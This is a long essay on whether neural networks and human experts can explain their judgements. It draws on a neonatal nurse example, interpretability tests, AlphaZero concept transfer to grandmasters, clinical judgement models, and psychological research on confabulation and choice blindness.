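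There may not always be a single best interpretation of a network. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) revives an argument by Davidson and the philosopher W. V. Quine that incompatible sets of beliefs and desires can fit all the evidence equally well. If so, a thought log would partly record its makers' choices about how to interpret the system. The argument applies to theories like Dennett's, on which the best interpretation settles what a system believes. It is a good reason not to treat the first interpretation that works as the only one. But researchers can also set any activation in a network to any value and run the same case again. This may not rule out every rival interpretation, but it should rule out many that observing behaviour alone could not.

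### What gives a network's states their content

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think researchers who look only inside a network are making a mistake. In *Making AI Intelligible*, they imagine Lucie, whose mortgage application fails because a network called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550. She points to a unit in the middle of the network whose output is 13,483 and asks what that number means about her. The bank says it means nothing by itself. Lucie wants to know how a meaningful score can result from other meaningful considerations, which is close to asking for the network's reasons.

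Cappelen and Dever compare this with trying to discover why a banknote is valuable by examining its atoms, then its molecules, and then its threads. The value depends on how people use the note, so a microscope will not reveal it. They argue that what a network's states are about likewise depends on the network's history and surroundings. SmartCredit's score is about creditworthiness partly because SmartCredit's designers trained it to match human assessors' scores. With different training data, the same initial network might have learned to estimate people's political affiliations.

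Theories of this kind were developed for people and need changing before they fit machines. A person's visual experience may represent a snake because their ancestors had to avoid snakes, but networks have no ancestors. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) suggests that there may be no single account of what gives content to both human and AI states. Cappelen and Dever would choose the account that gives people interpreting the system the most knowledge.

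Their approach works better for Lucie's score than for the number 13,483. The designers trained the network to produce good scores, and the bank uses those scores, but nobody trained that unit to mean anything or uses its output directly. If the network has reasons, they are probably in the middle of the network, where history and use give the least guidance about what a state means. Choosing the interpretation that teaches people the most may produce good explanations for them, but it is not obviously a way to discover the network's own reasons.

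If what a network's states are about depends on its history, it may also make no difference to what the network does. Two networks with identical weights and different histories could have states that are about different things, yet they would give the same output for every input. Chalmers suggests that some content depends only on a system's internal states. Researchers could say that a system represents "the clear liquid around here" rather than water, since representing water may depend on the system's surroundings. Something similar could be enough for the doctor on the ward. She needs to know which infants make a pattern active and what the pattern then does, and she can find out both without deciding what gives it its meaning.

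### A test for a network's own reasons

Suppose a researcher finds a pattern in the ward's network that is active whenever an infant's temperature is swinging. The risk score rises when she turns the pattern on for a healthy infant and falls when she turns it off for a sick one. The pattern would then be a cause of alarms, but it might still be only a trigger, as mottled skin was for the nurse who remembered her son's rash.

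A loose temperature probe could help the researcher tell a reason from a trigger, as the cold room would in the nurse's films. The researcher could look for a pattern that is active when a probe is loose, and turn it on together with the pattern for a swinging temperature. If the network uses the swinging temperature as evidence of infection, the temperature pattern should then add much less to the score. A fast heart rate should add as much as before, since a loose temperature probe is no reason to doubt it.

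The pattern should also have suitable effects on the network's other outputs. If the network predicts which infants will need help to stay warm, a swinging temperature should affect that prediction too, and a loose probe should weaken the effect. The altered model in the Eiffel Tower experiment failed a test of this kind because it could use the new location in only one direction.

The researcher would have to write down her predictions before running the tests, and compare them with the predictions of rival descriptions. For example, the pattern might instead respond to how often nurses take a temperature. She could check this by giving the network many steady readings, and then a few that vary widely.

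If a pattern passed these tests in cases the researcher had not used to find it, she would have good evidence that the network has reasons in the causal sense, meaning states that carry information about the infant and affect the network's judgement as that information should. On the causal view, we could hardly require more of the nurse, although Sellars and McDowell would still deny that the network recognises anything as a reason. If the swinging-temperature pattern raised the score just as much when the probe was loose, it would look like a trigger. If careful searches found no distinct patterns, or rival descriptions always predicted equally well, Ramsey, Stich and Garon would have the stronger case.

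A pattern could also pass every test without matching anything doctors have a word for. Chalmers expects that some of what AI systems represent may need new notation because no existing language can express it. The researcher could then show that the network had a reason for its alarm, and predict what would strengthen or cancel it, but be unable to tell the doctor what the reason was.

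## Whether an intuition can be put into words

The nurse can tell the doctor only that the baby looks wrong to her. She might be able to say more if someone questioned her patiently, or her judgement might depend on so many signs at once that nobody could describe it briefly. Several philosophers and AI researchers think much expert judgement is of the second kind, although psychologists have had some success in writing down experts' intuitions.

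### Knowing more than we can tell

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a friend's face among thousands, for example, but usually can't say how. Polanyi considered the objection that people can tell what they know if they have the right tools. The police had begun to show witnesses a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features, from which a witness could put together a good likeness of a face she had seen. Polanyi replied that she still couldn't say how she matched the nose she remembered with one in the collection.

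He was right that every explanation relies on some ability that it leaves unexplained, but an explanation can still be useful. Cooks can follow a recipe that doesn't tell them how to recognise an egg, and the police can use the likeness to look for a face.

Polanyi's other famous example, in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers to that side, and the resulting curve pushes her upright again. For a given lean, the curvature she needs is inversely proportional to the square of her speed, so at twice the speed the curve is only a quarter as tight. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride. The skill therefore has a short explanation that most riders can't give, so an expert's inability to explain a skill is poor evidence that no explanation exists.

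In *Intuition*, Harth extends the idea from skills to thinking in general. When someone catches a ball, her brain works out where it will land, but she is aware only of the result. The same happens when she does a simple multiplication or pictures a hammer. Harth calls such steps primitives, because they are the smallest steps a person is aware of, however much work the brain does within each one. Experts have more powerful primitives than beginners, so a chess player may see at once that a position is promising. Harth thinks people say "intuition" when a primitive gives them a result they can't explain afterwards. Someone who feels sure a mathematical conjecture is true calls this an intuition until she finds a proof, and then she cites the proof instead.

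As Harth points out, the proof is not why she first believed the conjecture. His account describes when people call a judgement an intuition, but not when they know what caused it. The nurse might stop calling her alarm an intuition after reading the infant's chart, even though nobody had learned any more about what alarmed her. A step that she can't break down may also have parts that an investigator can study.

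### Processes without a short description

In 1977 David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision, gave a reason why some abilities might have no short explanation. He distinguished two types of theory. A Type 1 theory identifies the problem that a process solves and shows why its method works, without following every step. A Type 2 theory is the best anyone can do when many processes act at once and their "interaction is its own simplest description", as Zerilli quotes him.

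Marr's example was a protein, a long chain that folds into a particular shape under many small forces. Only a few of these forces matter at any moment, but which ones matter keeps changing, so a theory that ignores most of them may predict the wrong shape. Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold has since learned to predict the shapes of many proteins accurately. But AlphaFold is a large neural network, and it has not given biologists the kind of short theory that Marr doubted they would find.

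Zerilli reports that the philosopher Margaret Boden suggested human expertise could be too complex for anyone to understand, even with a Type 2 theory of it. In the 1980s, neural network researchers responded by settling for partial explanations. They damaged part of a network to see what it could no longer do, or looked for inputs that produced similar activations.

In *Limits to Legibility*, Kulveit thinks that mastery of a subject often consists of a well-trained process that the expert can't inspect. He compares experts to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo searches through possible moves and uses a neural network to judge how promising each position is. Someone could list the moves it searched, but the network's judgements depend on training on a huge number of games, and nobody could easily trace a single judgement back to those games.

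An engineer could make AlphaGo display a few sequences of moves that agreed with the network's judgement. Kulveit says that these might convince a viewer but would give her only a superficial understanding. He thinks people often do something similar, reaching a conclusion by a hidden process and then producing an argument for it. One sign is that they keep the conclusion after someone refutes the argument. Kulveit offers no experiments, and his comparison with AlphaGo shows how expertise could work but not how often it works that way.

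### Predicting an expert's judgements

Someone who claims to have explained an expert's intuition may be able to predict her judgements, name the cues she responds to, or teach other people to judge as well as she does. Doing one of these doesn't guarantee being able to do the others. A network trained on the alarms the nurse has raised might predict her next one without anyone learning which cues she responds to, and Polanyi's rule describes how cyclists keep their balance without teaching anyone to ride.

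In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested how well a simple formula could stand in for an expert. He used 29 clinical psychologists' ratings of how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. The psychologists had only each patient's 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Many clinicians believed that adding up the scores would miss a great deal because the pattern of scores mattered. Goldberg fitted a linear model, with a fixed weight for each score, to each clinician's ratings. He did not use the true diagnoses, so each model could learn only from the clinician.

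The typical clinician's ratings correlated at 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's at 0.31. The model was more accurate than the clinician it imitated in 86 per cent of comparisons. Even when Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, the model was more accurate in 72 per cent of comparisons.

An equation shows how a copy can be better than the original:

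clinician's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

model's accuracy = G × Rₑ

All four quantities are correlations, and the figures here are for the typical clinician:

- Rₑ (0.46) is how well the best possible linear formula predicts the diagnoses.
- G (0.68) is how closely the clinician's model agrees with that formula.
- Rₛ (0.77) is how well the model predicts the clinician's own ratings.
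- C (0.08) is how far the clinician is right when she departs from her model, in cases where the best formula is wrong too.

The model's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or about 0.31. The clinician's is 0.31 × 0.77, or about 0.24, plus about 0.05 for what she notices that the formula misses. These add up to slightly more than her actual accuracy of 0.28 because of rounding. Her departures from her model therefore contain some insight, but she loses more accuracy by being inconsistent. Boredom, tiredness and distraction can lead her to rate the same profile differently on different days.

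Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians removed much of this inconsistency. The average had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a model of the average did slightly worse, at 0.33. This suggests that the clinicians knew a little more than a linear formula could express.

Goldberg showed that a model can predict an expert's judgements fairly well, but not how she makes them. He thought it was probably inappropriate to use such models to explain how clinicians combine cues. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, found that even linear models with random weights could outdo real judges, so a model can be accurate without using the expert's weights.

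### Naming the cues

Goldberg knew that the clinicians had only 11 scores to judge from, but an investigator on a ward has to find out what information a nurse is using. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter tried to do this in *Critical Decision Method* (1993), a study of nurses who often recognised infections in newborn babies before the test results came back.

They interviewed 17 nurses, who had worked in neonatal intensive care for about eight years on average. Each nurse recalled an occasion when her assessment had made a real difference to an infant. The nurses first told their stories in their own words and were often vague about what they had noticed. The interviewers then went back over the events and asked about particular moments, including what the nurse had seen and what it had meant to her. The nurses gave much more detail in response. Of the 70 cues the researchers collected,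 25 did not appear in the medical and training literature they checked. According to Kahneman and Klein, a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

This is strong evidence that "I just knew" may be only an expert's first answer. It doesn't show that all 70 cues influenced the nurses. They were recalling past successes, and a nurse who later learned that an infant had an infection might remember signs she had not noticed at the time. According to a summary on the grants website Grantome, the researchers planned to have experienced and novice nurses evaluate the results. Other nurses' agreement would show that the cues were plausible, but a researcher would need something like the altered films to find out whether the cues had caused the alarms.

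A list of cues may also leave out how nurses combine them. Miletello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills*, studied how nurses recognise a bowel disease that kills 20 to 40 per cent of the newborn babies who develop it. Some early signs are worrying only when they occur together. A novice who treated each sign as a separate warning would raise far too many alarms. The evidence from nursing is also limited. *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing* found only eight separate studies that used this kind of interview, five of them about the cues nurses use.

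### Passing on the skill

Someone can know what to look for and still be unable to see it. *From beginner to expert*, a study of critical care nurses, found that those at different levels of skill notice and respond to different things in their patients. An experienced nurse can tell a beginner to look for poor muscle tone, but the beginner may not recognise it until he has handled many infants.

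Training can supply some of that experience. Kahneman and Klein report that a related project turned the neonatal nurses' cues into a training programme. Saravanan, Jones and colleagues describe a similar curriculum on sepsis in adults, which uses realistic simulations, in *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method*. Klein's *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (2016) describes training in which people rank several options and write down their reasons before they see how experts reasoned about the same case. A programme passes on the skill only if trainees then judge new cases better. The one-minute sheet for chick sexing had this effect, at least with photographs.

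Chess provides some evidence that people can learn a skill from a machine without anyone naming it. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that its activations still contained many human chess concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that human players did not already have.

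They started from positions in which AlphaZero had searched several possible continuations, and compared the one it preferred with ones it rated lower. They then looked for a list of numbers v, with the smallest total size, that satisfied:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at each step

z⁺ stands for the network's activations in the preferred continuation and z⁻ for those in a rejected one. The dot product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results, which measures how strongly the concept is present. Keeping v small makes most of its entries zero, so it picks out only a few features of the activations. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if examples of it helped another program learn and it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones.

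They then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. None saw a name or description of any concept. In one of the researchers' examples, most players would continue to attack Black's exposed king, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board.

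| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

After studying a few sample sequences, the grandmasters together chose AlphaZero's move 24 times out of 51, up from 13 out of 52. They did better in positions they had not seen, which counts against Kulveit's claim that such sequences give only a superficial understanding.

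But the experiment was small and had no comparison group. The grandmasters may simply have learned that the answer would be a surprising move. The earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that some of them had mentioned AlphaZero's move but chosen another, so they might have improved just by becoming more willing to play strange moves. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. If each of the ten changes had been equally likely to be an improvement or a decline, there would have been at least eight improvements about 5 per cent of the time. A better test would give some players AlphaZero's solutions for one set of concepts and then test them on another.

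### Whether giving reasons makes judgement worse

Kulveit also argues that demanding reasons can do harm. A Go master who played only the moves he could best justify would become a weaker player. People might also abandon a good judgement because they had given a bad argument for it. If pressed for a reason, the nurse might say that the infant had refused his last feed. The doctor might then learn that the infant's father had fed him an hour earlier, and dismiss her alarm. Kulveit would prefer her to say that she can't explain her feeling, and to describe the experience behind it and how often such feelings have been right.

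The best-known evidence for such harm is an experiment with strawberry jam. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, had 49 students taste five jams that experts at the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, while the others wrote about something unrelated. The average correlation between students' ratings and the experts' rankings was 0.11 for those who had analysed their reasons, compared with 0.55 for those who hadn't. Wilson and Schooler suggested that people who look for reasons find ones that are easy to put into words, and then change their opinions to match.

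A student who disagrees with experts about jam isn't necessarily mistaken. In 1993 Wilson and several colleagues avoided this problem by letting students choose a poster to take home and later asking how satisfied they were with it. A few weeks after choosing, students who had first analysed their reasons were less satisfied than those who hadn't.

Later research suggests that the harm depends on the task. John McMackin and Paul Slovic (2000) found in *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?* that giving reasons made people worse at predicting how much others would like advertisements, but better at factual estimates such as the length of the Amazon. Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best (2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke while doing a task with people who did it silently. Thinking aloud made no difference to accuracy,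 but participants who explained their thoughts or actions generally did better.

In related work, Schooler found that describing a face makes it harder to recognise, and a large replication confirmed the effect but found it to be smaller. In the original 1990 experiment, people who had described a bank robber from a video were 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than people who had not. In 2014, more than twenty laboratories repeated the experiment with the same delay before the description and found a difference of 16 points. The difference was only 4 points when people wrote the description straight after the video.

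These results don't support a general rule against asking experts for reasons. Asking seems riskiest when the judgement depends on how something looks or tastes and the person has to give reasons before making up her mind. The nurse's judgement is partly of this kind, although none of these experiments tested anyone with her experience. As a precaution, she could record how worried she is before the doctor asks her why.

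### Showing that there is no explanation

Marr warned that failing to find a Type 1 theory does not show that none exists. To show that a judgement has no explanation, a researcher must first decide what would count as one. She might accept any rule that uses up to three of ten signs, each of which an infant either has or lacks. Three signs can be chosen from ten in 120 ways. Any three signs can occur in eight combinations, and a rule assigns "sepsis" or "no sepsis" to each combination, so each choice of signs allows 2⁸ = 256 rules. There are therefore at most 30,720 rules, and a computer could compare all of them with the nurse's judgements of filmed infants.

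The researcher should also show the nurse some films twice. If she judges the same film differently the second time, the change may have a cause, such as tiredness, but no rule about the infant could predict it. Finally, the researcher should train a large neural network to predict the nurse's judgements. Suppose the nurse agrees with herself 95 per cent of the time, the network predicts 93 per cent of her judgements of new films, and the best short rule predicts 75 per cent. The films would then contain nearly all the information needed to predict her judgements, but no rule with three of the ten signs could predict them as well as the network does.

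Even this would not rule out a short explanation in other terms. A researcher who recorded only the weight and colour of day-old chicks would find no good rule for sexing them, because she hadn't measured the shape of the bead. Similarly, *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports detecting human chess concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers of a strong chess network, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may hold familiar ones in a form that the method could not detect.

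Allowing rules of any kind would not solve the researcher's problem either. Ten signs permit 2¹⁰²⁴ different patterns of judgement, and there are fewer than 2²⁰¹ rules of 200 binary digits or fewer, so nearly all the patterns have no rule that short. But mathematicians have proved that no general method can find the shortest description of every pattern. She might know that most patterns lack a short rule and still be unable to show that the nurse's pattern lacks one.

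A single judgement may be easy to explain even when the expert's general method is not. Schut and colleagues admit that they can't fully describe one of AlphaZero's concepts, but they can explain a move that illustrates it. AlphaZero attacks with a bishop, Black pushes a pawn to drive it away, and the bishop retreats to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it immediately. The pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king, so White can later sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. Similarly, the altered films could show what alarmed the nurse about one infant, even if nobody could write a rule for all the others.

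## How well people's stated reasons match the causes of their choices

Hinton's remark that people who have to explain a decision "make up a story" repeats a claim that psychologists have tested since the 1970s. Testing it requires finding out what caused a choice without relying on the person's own account. The evidence is more mixed than the most famous experiments suggest, though some writers cite the results to argue that machines should not have to explain their decisions.

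### Four identical pairs of stockings

In one of those experiments, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson pretended to run a consumer survey and asked shoppers to choose between four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The shoppers didn't know that the pairs were identical. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by about four to one, according to PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*. When the researchers asked why, the shoppers mentioned features such as softness or colour. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked about it directly.

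In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) used this and many other experiments to argue that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. If someone asks for your mother's maiden name, it comes to mind at once, but you can't say how you found it. Nisbett and Wilson thought that choosing and judging work the same way, except that people readily explain their choices. They proposed that people base these explanations on their theories about what usually causes such choices. A shopper who believes people like soft stockings will say she chose hers for their softness.

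On this account, people are sometimes right about their reasons, but only because their theory happens to fit the case. Their reports should be accurate when the real cause is easy to notice and seems plausible, and inaccurate otherwise. For example, few people would mention the order of the stockings, because few would expect it to matter.

Other experiments suggest that people can miss even a change in their own opinions. In 1970 Daryl Bem and a colleague had people write essays against their own views. Writing such an essay tends to shift the writer's opinion towards it if she feels she was free to refuse. When the researchers asked the writers what they had thought a week earlier, the writers described their new opinions as their old ones. People in a comparison group remembered their earlier opinions accurately.

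### What the shoppers may have known

In 1978 the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson's test was unfair. Nisbett and Wilson knew that position mattered because they had compared the choices of many shoppers, but each shopper made only one choice from one arrangement. Even if a shopper remembered everything that went through her mind, including that the last pair she picked up seemed the best, she had no way to tell that she would have preferred a different pair if it had been in that position.

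The shoppers' answers may also have been true in a way that the experiment could not detect. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, imagines three people who each choose the right-most pair and say they chose it because it was the brightest:

- Sylvia's pair looks brightest to her, perhaps because of its position, and she chooses it for that reason.
- Roberto chooses his pair because of its position, and only thinks of brightness when someone asks him to explain.
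- Swati also chooses because of position, but she takes the question as a request to justify her choice, so she mentions a good feature of stockings.

Only Roberto confabulates, meaning he sincerely gives an explanation without having evidence for it. Sylvia is wrong about the stockings, but she correctly states her motivating reason. The position of the stockings is an earlier explanatory reason that she doesn't know about. Bortolotti thinks most shoppers were like Roberto, but we can't tell this from their answers alone. Researchers could have learned more by asking some shoppers to rate the brightness of each pair before anyone mentioned choosing.

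*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with the psychological causes of that process. On this view, a shopper could learn through introspection how she went about deciding, even if introspection did not reveal what had influenced her. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it would not help the doctor on the ward much, because he wants to know what set off the nurse's suspicion, and the shoppers were wrong about that kind of fact.

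Wilson later withdrew the broadest version of the 1977 claim. In *Strangers to Ourselves* (2002), he accepted that people have privileged access to the causes of their responses when conscious thought produced them. He still held that unconscious processes produce much of what people do, and that people can only infer the causes of that behaviour.

### Choice blindness

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported an experiment in which people explained choices they had not made. An experimenter showed each participant pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. He then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. In a few cases he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants reported only 13 per cent of these switches at the time. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, though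 the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

Johansson and his colleagues called this choice blindness. Taya, Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment on a computer in Singapore and found a similar rate (*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 2014). Their 32 participants reported 27 of 160 switches, or 17 per cent, while typing their explanations. When the researchers asked afterwards about any problems with the task, 12 people who had said nothing earlier mentioned the switches. That brought the total who reported a switch to 24 out of 32, although some of them may have been guessing.

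Johansson and his colleagues also compared people's explanations of switched choices with their explanations of real ones, and found no significant differences in content. They suggested that people might be inventing their reasons in both cases, but the similarity doesn't show this. Someone who looks at a photograph and lists what is attractive about the face will say much the same things whether or not he chose it, so explanations of real choices could be accurate and still resemble invented ones.

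People often fail to correct altered answers even on subjects they are likely to care about, such as politics before an election. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) reports a study carried out in Buenos Aires just before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. Magicians asked 56 passers-by how far they agreed with 12 political statements, secretly reversed some of their answers, and then asked them to justify those answers. The passers-by corrected 40 per cent of the reversed answers they had to justify, and when they did, they assumed they had made the mistake themselves. None of them changed their mind about whom to vote for.

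Nearly 2,500 people completed an online version in which two of their answers were reversed. They let 55 per cent of the 4,848 reversed answers stand. They asked to change a reversed answer about a quarter of the time when their opinion on the statement was weak, and much more often when it was strong. But participants were not asked for reasons, so the online version shows only that people accepted answers they had not given.

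Of the 816 people who accepted both reversed answers, 60 per cent gave those answers their two lowest confidence ratings. Each person had rated their confidence in four answers, two of them reversed, so this would have happened about one time in six if the reversals had made no difference. Part of the reason is that the reversed answers were always mild, and people are less confident about mild opinions. But when Rieznik and colleagues compared answers of similar strength, average confidence was still lower for the reversed ones, at 74 out of 100 compared with 80. This suggests that something about the false answers bothered people even though they did not object to them.

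Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, investigated when people are most likely to be misled about their own choices. Thirty participants watched a face and a spiral, one laid over the other, and chose which to concentrate on. A computer worked out their choice from the signals picked up by electrodes on the scalp. The screen then showed participants their choice, but in a quarter of cases it showed the wrong one. Finally, participants reported what they had chosen and how sure they were.

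| What the screen displayed | Correct overall | Correct when confident | Correct when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's choice | 71% | 80% | 58% |
| The other picture | 57% | 46% | 66% |

Confident people are usually right more often than unsure ones, but misleading feedback reversed this. Confident mistakes were most common when the brain signals behind the original choice were weak and variable. Rebouillat and colleagues conclude that people combine what they can detect of their own decision with outside clues, and rely on those clues when they can detect little.

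These figures depend on the computer's reading of people's choices, which was right only 78 per cent of the time in training. Whenever it misread a choice, the "wrong" picture was the one the person had actually chosen, and a participant who confidently agreed with it would have counted as mistaken. These errors can't account for the whole effect, because people also did worse after misleading feedback than after no feedback, but they make the number of confident mistakes uncertain. The experiment also tested only whether people knew what they had chosen, not whether they knew why.

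### Noticing a switch and saying nothing

People may notice a switch without mentioning it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, looked for signs of this by measuring people's pupils, which widen when they are surprised. In their first experiment, 41 people saw 30 pairs of colour photographs on a screen and guessed which picture in each pair had received the higher rating in a competition. Eight times, the computer then showed them the picture they had rejected, and an experimenter asked them to explain why they had chosen it.

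Participants mentioned 56 per cent of these switches at the time. Afterwards, when they looked through all 30 pairs, they picked out 84 per cent of the switched ones, including 83 per cent of those they hadn't mentioned. They wrongly picked about 3 per cent of the other pairs. Their pupils had also widened about as much at the switches they didn't mention as at those they did.

Ten people never mentioned a switch during the experiment. Nine of them later said they had thought the switches were part of it, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen anyway. One participant reacted to an early switch with "Huh? I did not choose that", and then explained why they had chosen it. People who do this are answering the question the experimenter seems to want answered. They don't believe what they are saying, so they are not confabulating in Bortolotti's sense.

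The second experiment used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, which are closer to those in the original study, and its results are less clear. The 23 participants later recognised only 29 per cent of the switches they hadn't mentioned, and they wrongly identified about 9 per cent of unswitched pairs as switched. Their pupils widened even at switches that they neither mentioned nor recognised later. They may have noticed these switches and forgotten them, since unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, or their pupils may have responded to a mismatch they were not aware of.

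Grassi and colleagues accept that their findings may not apply fully to the original card trick. People expect computers to make errors, but someone who sees a photograph passed across a table has good reason to doubt their memory. The high number of switches could also have made people suspicious. Even so, the 13 per cent figure can no longer be used to estimate how many switches people notice, because it includes only the ones they mentioned.

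### Moral dumbfounding

People also make moral judgements that they can't defend. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college who sleep together once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret, and feel closer afterwards. Most people said this was wrong. When Haidt asked why, they often mentioned the risk of pregnancy or of damage to the relationship, although the story seemed to rule out both. Many ran out of reasons without changing their minds, which Haidt called moral dumbfounding. He concluded that an emotional reaction, such as disgust, had caused the judgement and that the reasons came afterwards.

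Critics reply that many participants did have reasons, because they didn't believe the story's assurances that no harm was done. When Edward Royzman and colleagues asked people about this in 2015, many doubted that such an encounter would leave the siblings unharmed. Participants could also have thought that Julie and Mark were wrong to take the risk, however things turned out. Railton compares the pair to siblings who play Russian roulette once, survive, and feel closer for it. Hardly anyone would say the happy ending made the game acceptable.

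Other people may think incest is wrong whatever its consequences. As Bortolotti notes, someone who accepts a moral rule against it may need no further reason. If so, "it's just wrong" could be an accurate report of why she condemns it, even if an interviewer finds that answer unsatisfying.

The critics show that dumbfounded people could have had reasons, but they still need evidence that those reasons produced the judgement. Researchers could test this by changing the story. People who really object because of the risk of pregnancy should object less if Mark is infertile, and those who object because they doubt the happy ending should object less if they read about the siblings' contented lives forty years later. If no such change made a difference, Haidt's interpretation would look more likely.

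Bortolotti thinks there is better evidence for it in experiments by Simone Schnall and colleagues, who found that a bad smell or a dirty desk made people's moral judgements harsher. Nobody thinks a dirty desk is a reason to condemn someone, so this would be a clear case of a hidden cause. But when Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined many such experiments in 2015, they found only a small average effect, which disappeared once they allowed for journals' tendency to favour positive results.

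### When people describe their choices accurately

Nisbett and Wilson's theory implies that other people should be able to explain your choices about as well as you can. If you work out your reasons from common assumptions about what people like, anyone who shares those assumptions and sees what you chose can do the same.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested this in five studies with 1,144 people. Researchers have since adapted its procedure for language models. Participants first made 100 choices, each between two imaginary homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them and what method they had used to decide. A separate group did the same with real films, and had to watch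 the trailer for one of the films they had chosen.

The researchers then worked out what had driven each person's choices by finding the formula that best fitted those choices. In the most thorough method, a person in effect applies a linear model with a weight for each attribute, like the models Goldberg fitted to clinicians' ratings. She can simplify this by considering only the most important attribute, giving equal weight to all the attributes she cares about, or noting only which home is better on each attribute, not by how much.

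People's choices can reveal the method they used to choose. Suppose a tenant gives size a weight of 0.5, and the kitchen and quietness 0.3 each. Home A scores 0.9 for size, 0.2 for its kitchen and 0.3 for quietness. Home B scores 0.3 for size, 0.6 for its kitchen and 0.7 for quietness.

| Method | Home A | Home B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full calculation | 0.45 + 0.06 + 0.09 = 0.60 | 0.15 + 0.18 + 0.21 = 0.54 | A |
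| Size only | 0.9 | 0.3 | A |
| Equal weights | 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.4 | 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.6 | B |
| Better or worse only | 0.5 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | B |

If she chooses A, she probably didn't use either of the last two methods. Her choices between other pairs of homes would distinguish the first two, and a hundred choices are usually enough to estimate both her method and her weights. Earlier researchers assumed that everyone used the full calculation, but Morris and colleagues found that only 40 per cent of people did. The older studies therefore compared many people's reports with the wrong formula, which probably made the reports look less accurate than they were.

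People described the weight they gave each attribute well. The correlation between the weights they reported and the weights that fitted their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films, where 1 would be a perfect match. Excluding people who had used only one attribute, and so had an easier task, the averages were 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate about their method. Between 35 and 47 per cent identified the whole method correctly, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

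The researchers tested whether outsiders could do as well by showing each participant's choices to another person, who was paid for accurate answers about the weights and the method. The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below what the participants had achieved without payment. Observers could infer a good deal, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect, but the participants knew more about how they had chosen.

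The results surprised specialists. The researchers described the studies of homes to 147 experts on decision-making, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the weights. Only three predicted a figure as high as 0.80. The experts' average prediction for the method, however, was 36 per cent, which was almost exactly right.

That extra knowledge need not come from introspection. A participant might have remembered looking for a flat last year, or already known that she hates small rooms. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. But they accept that their studies can't rule out this possibility.

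A more important limit is that the experiment made the possible causes easier to see than they are in most real decisions. A table listed every attribute, and the researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. The researchers also varied the order of the two homes but asked only about the attributes and the shortcuts. A participant could therefore have reported her weights perfectly and still have been as unaware of a position effect as the shoppers were.

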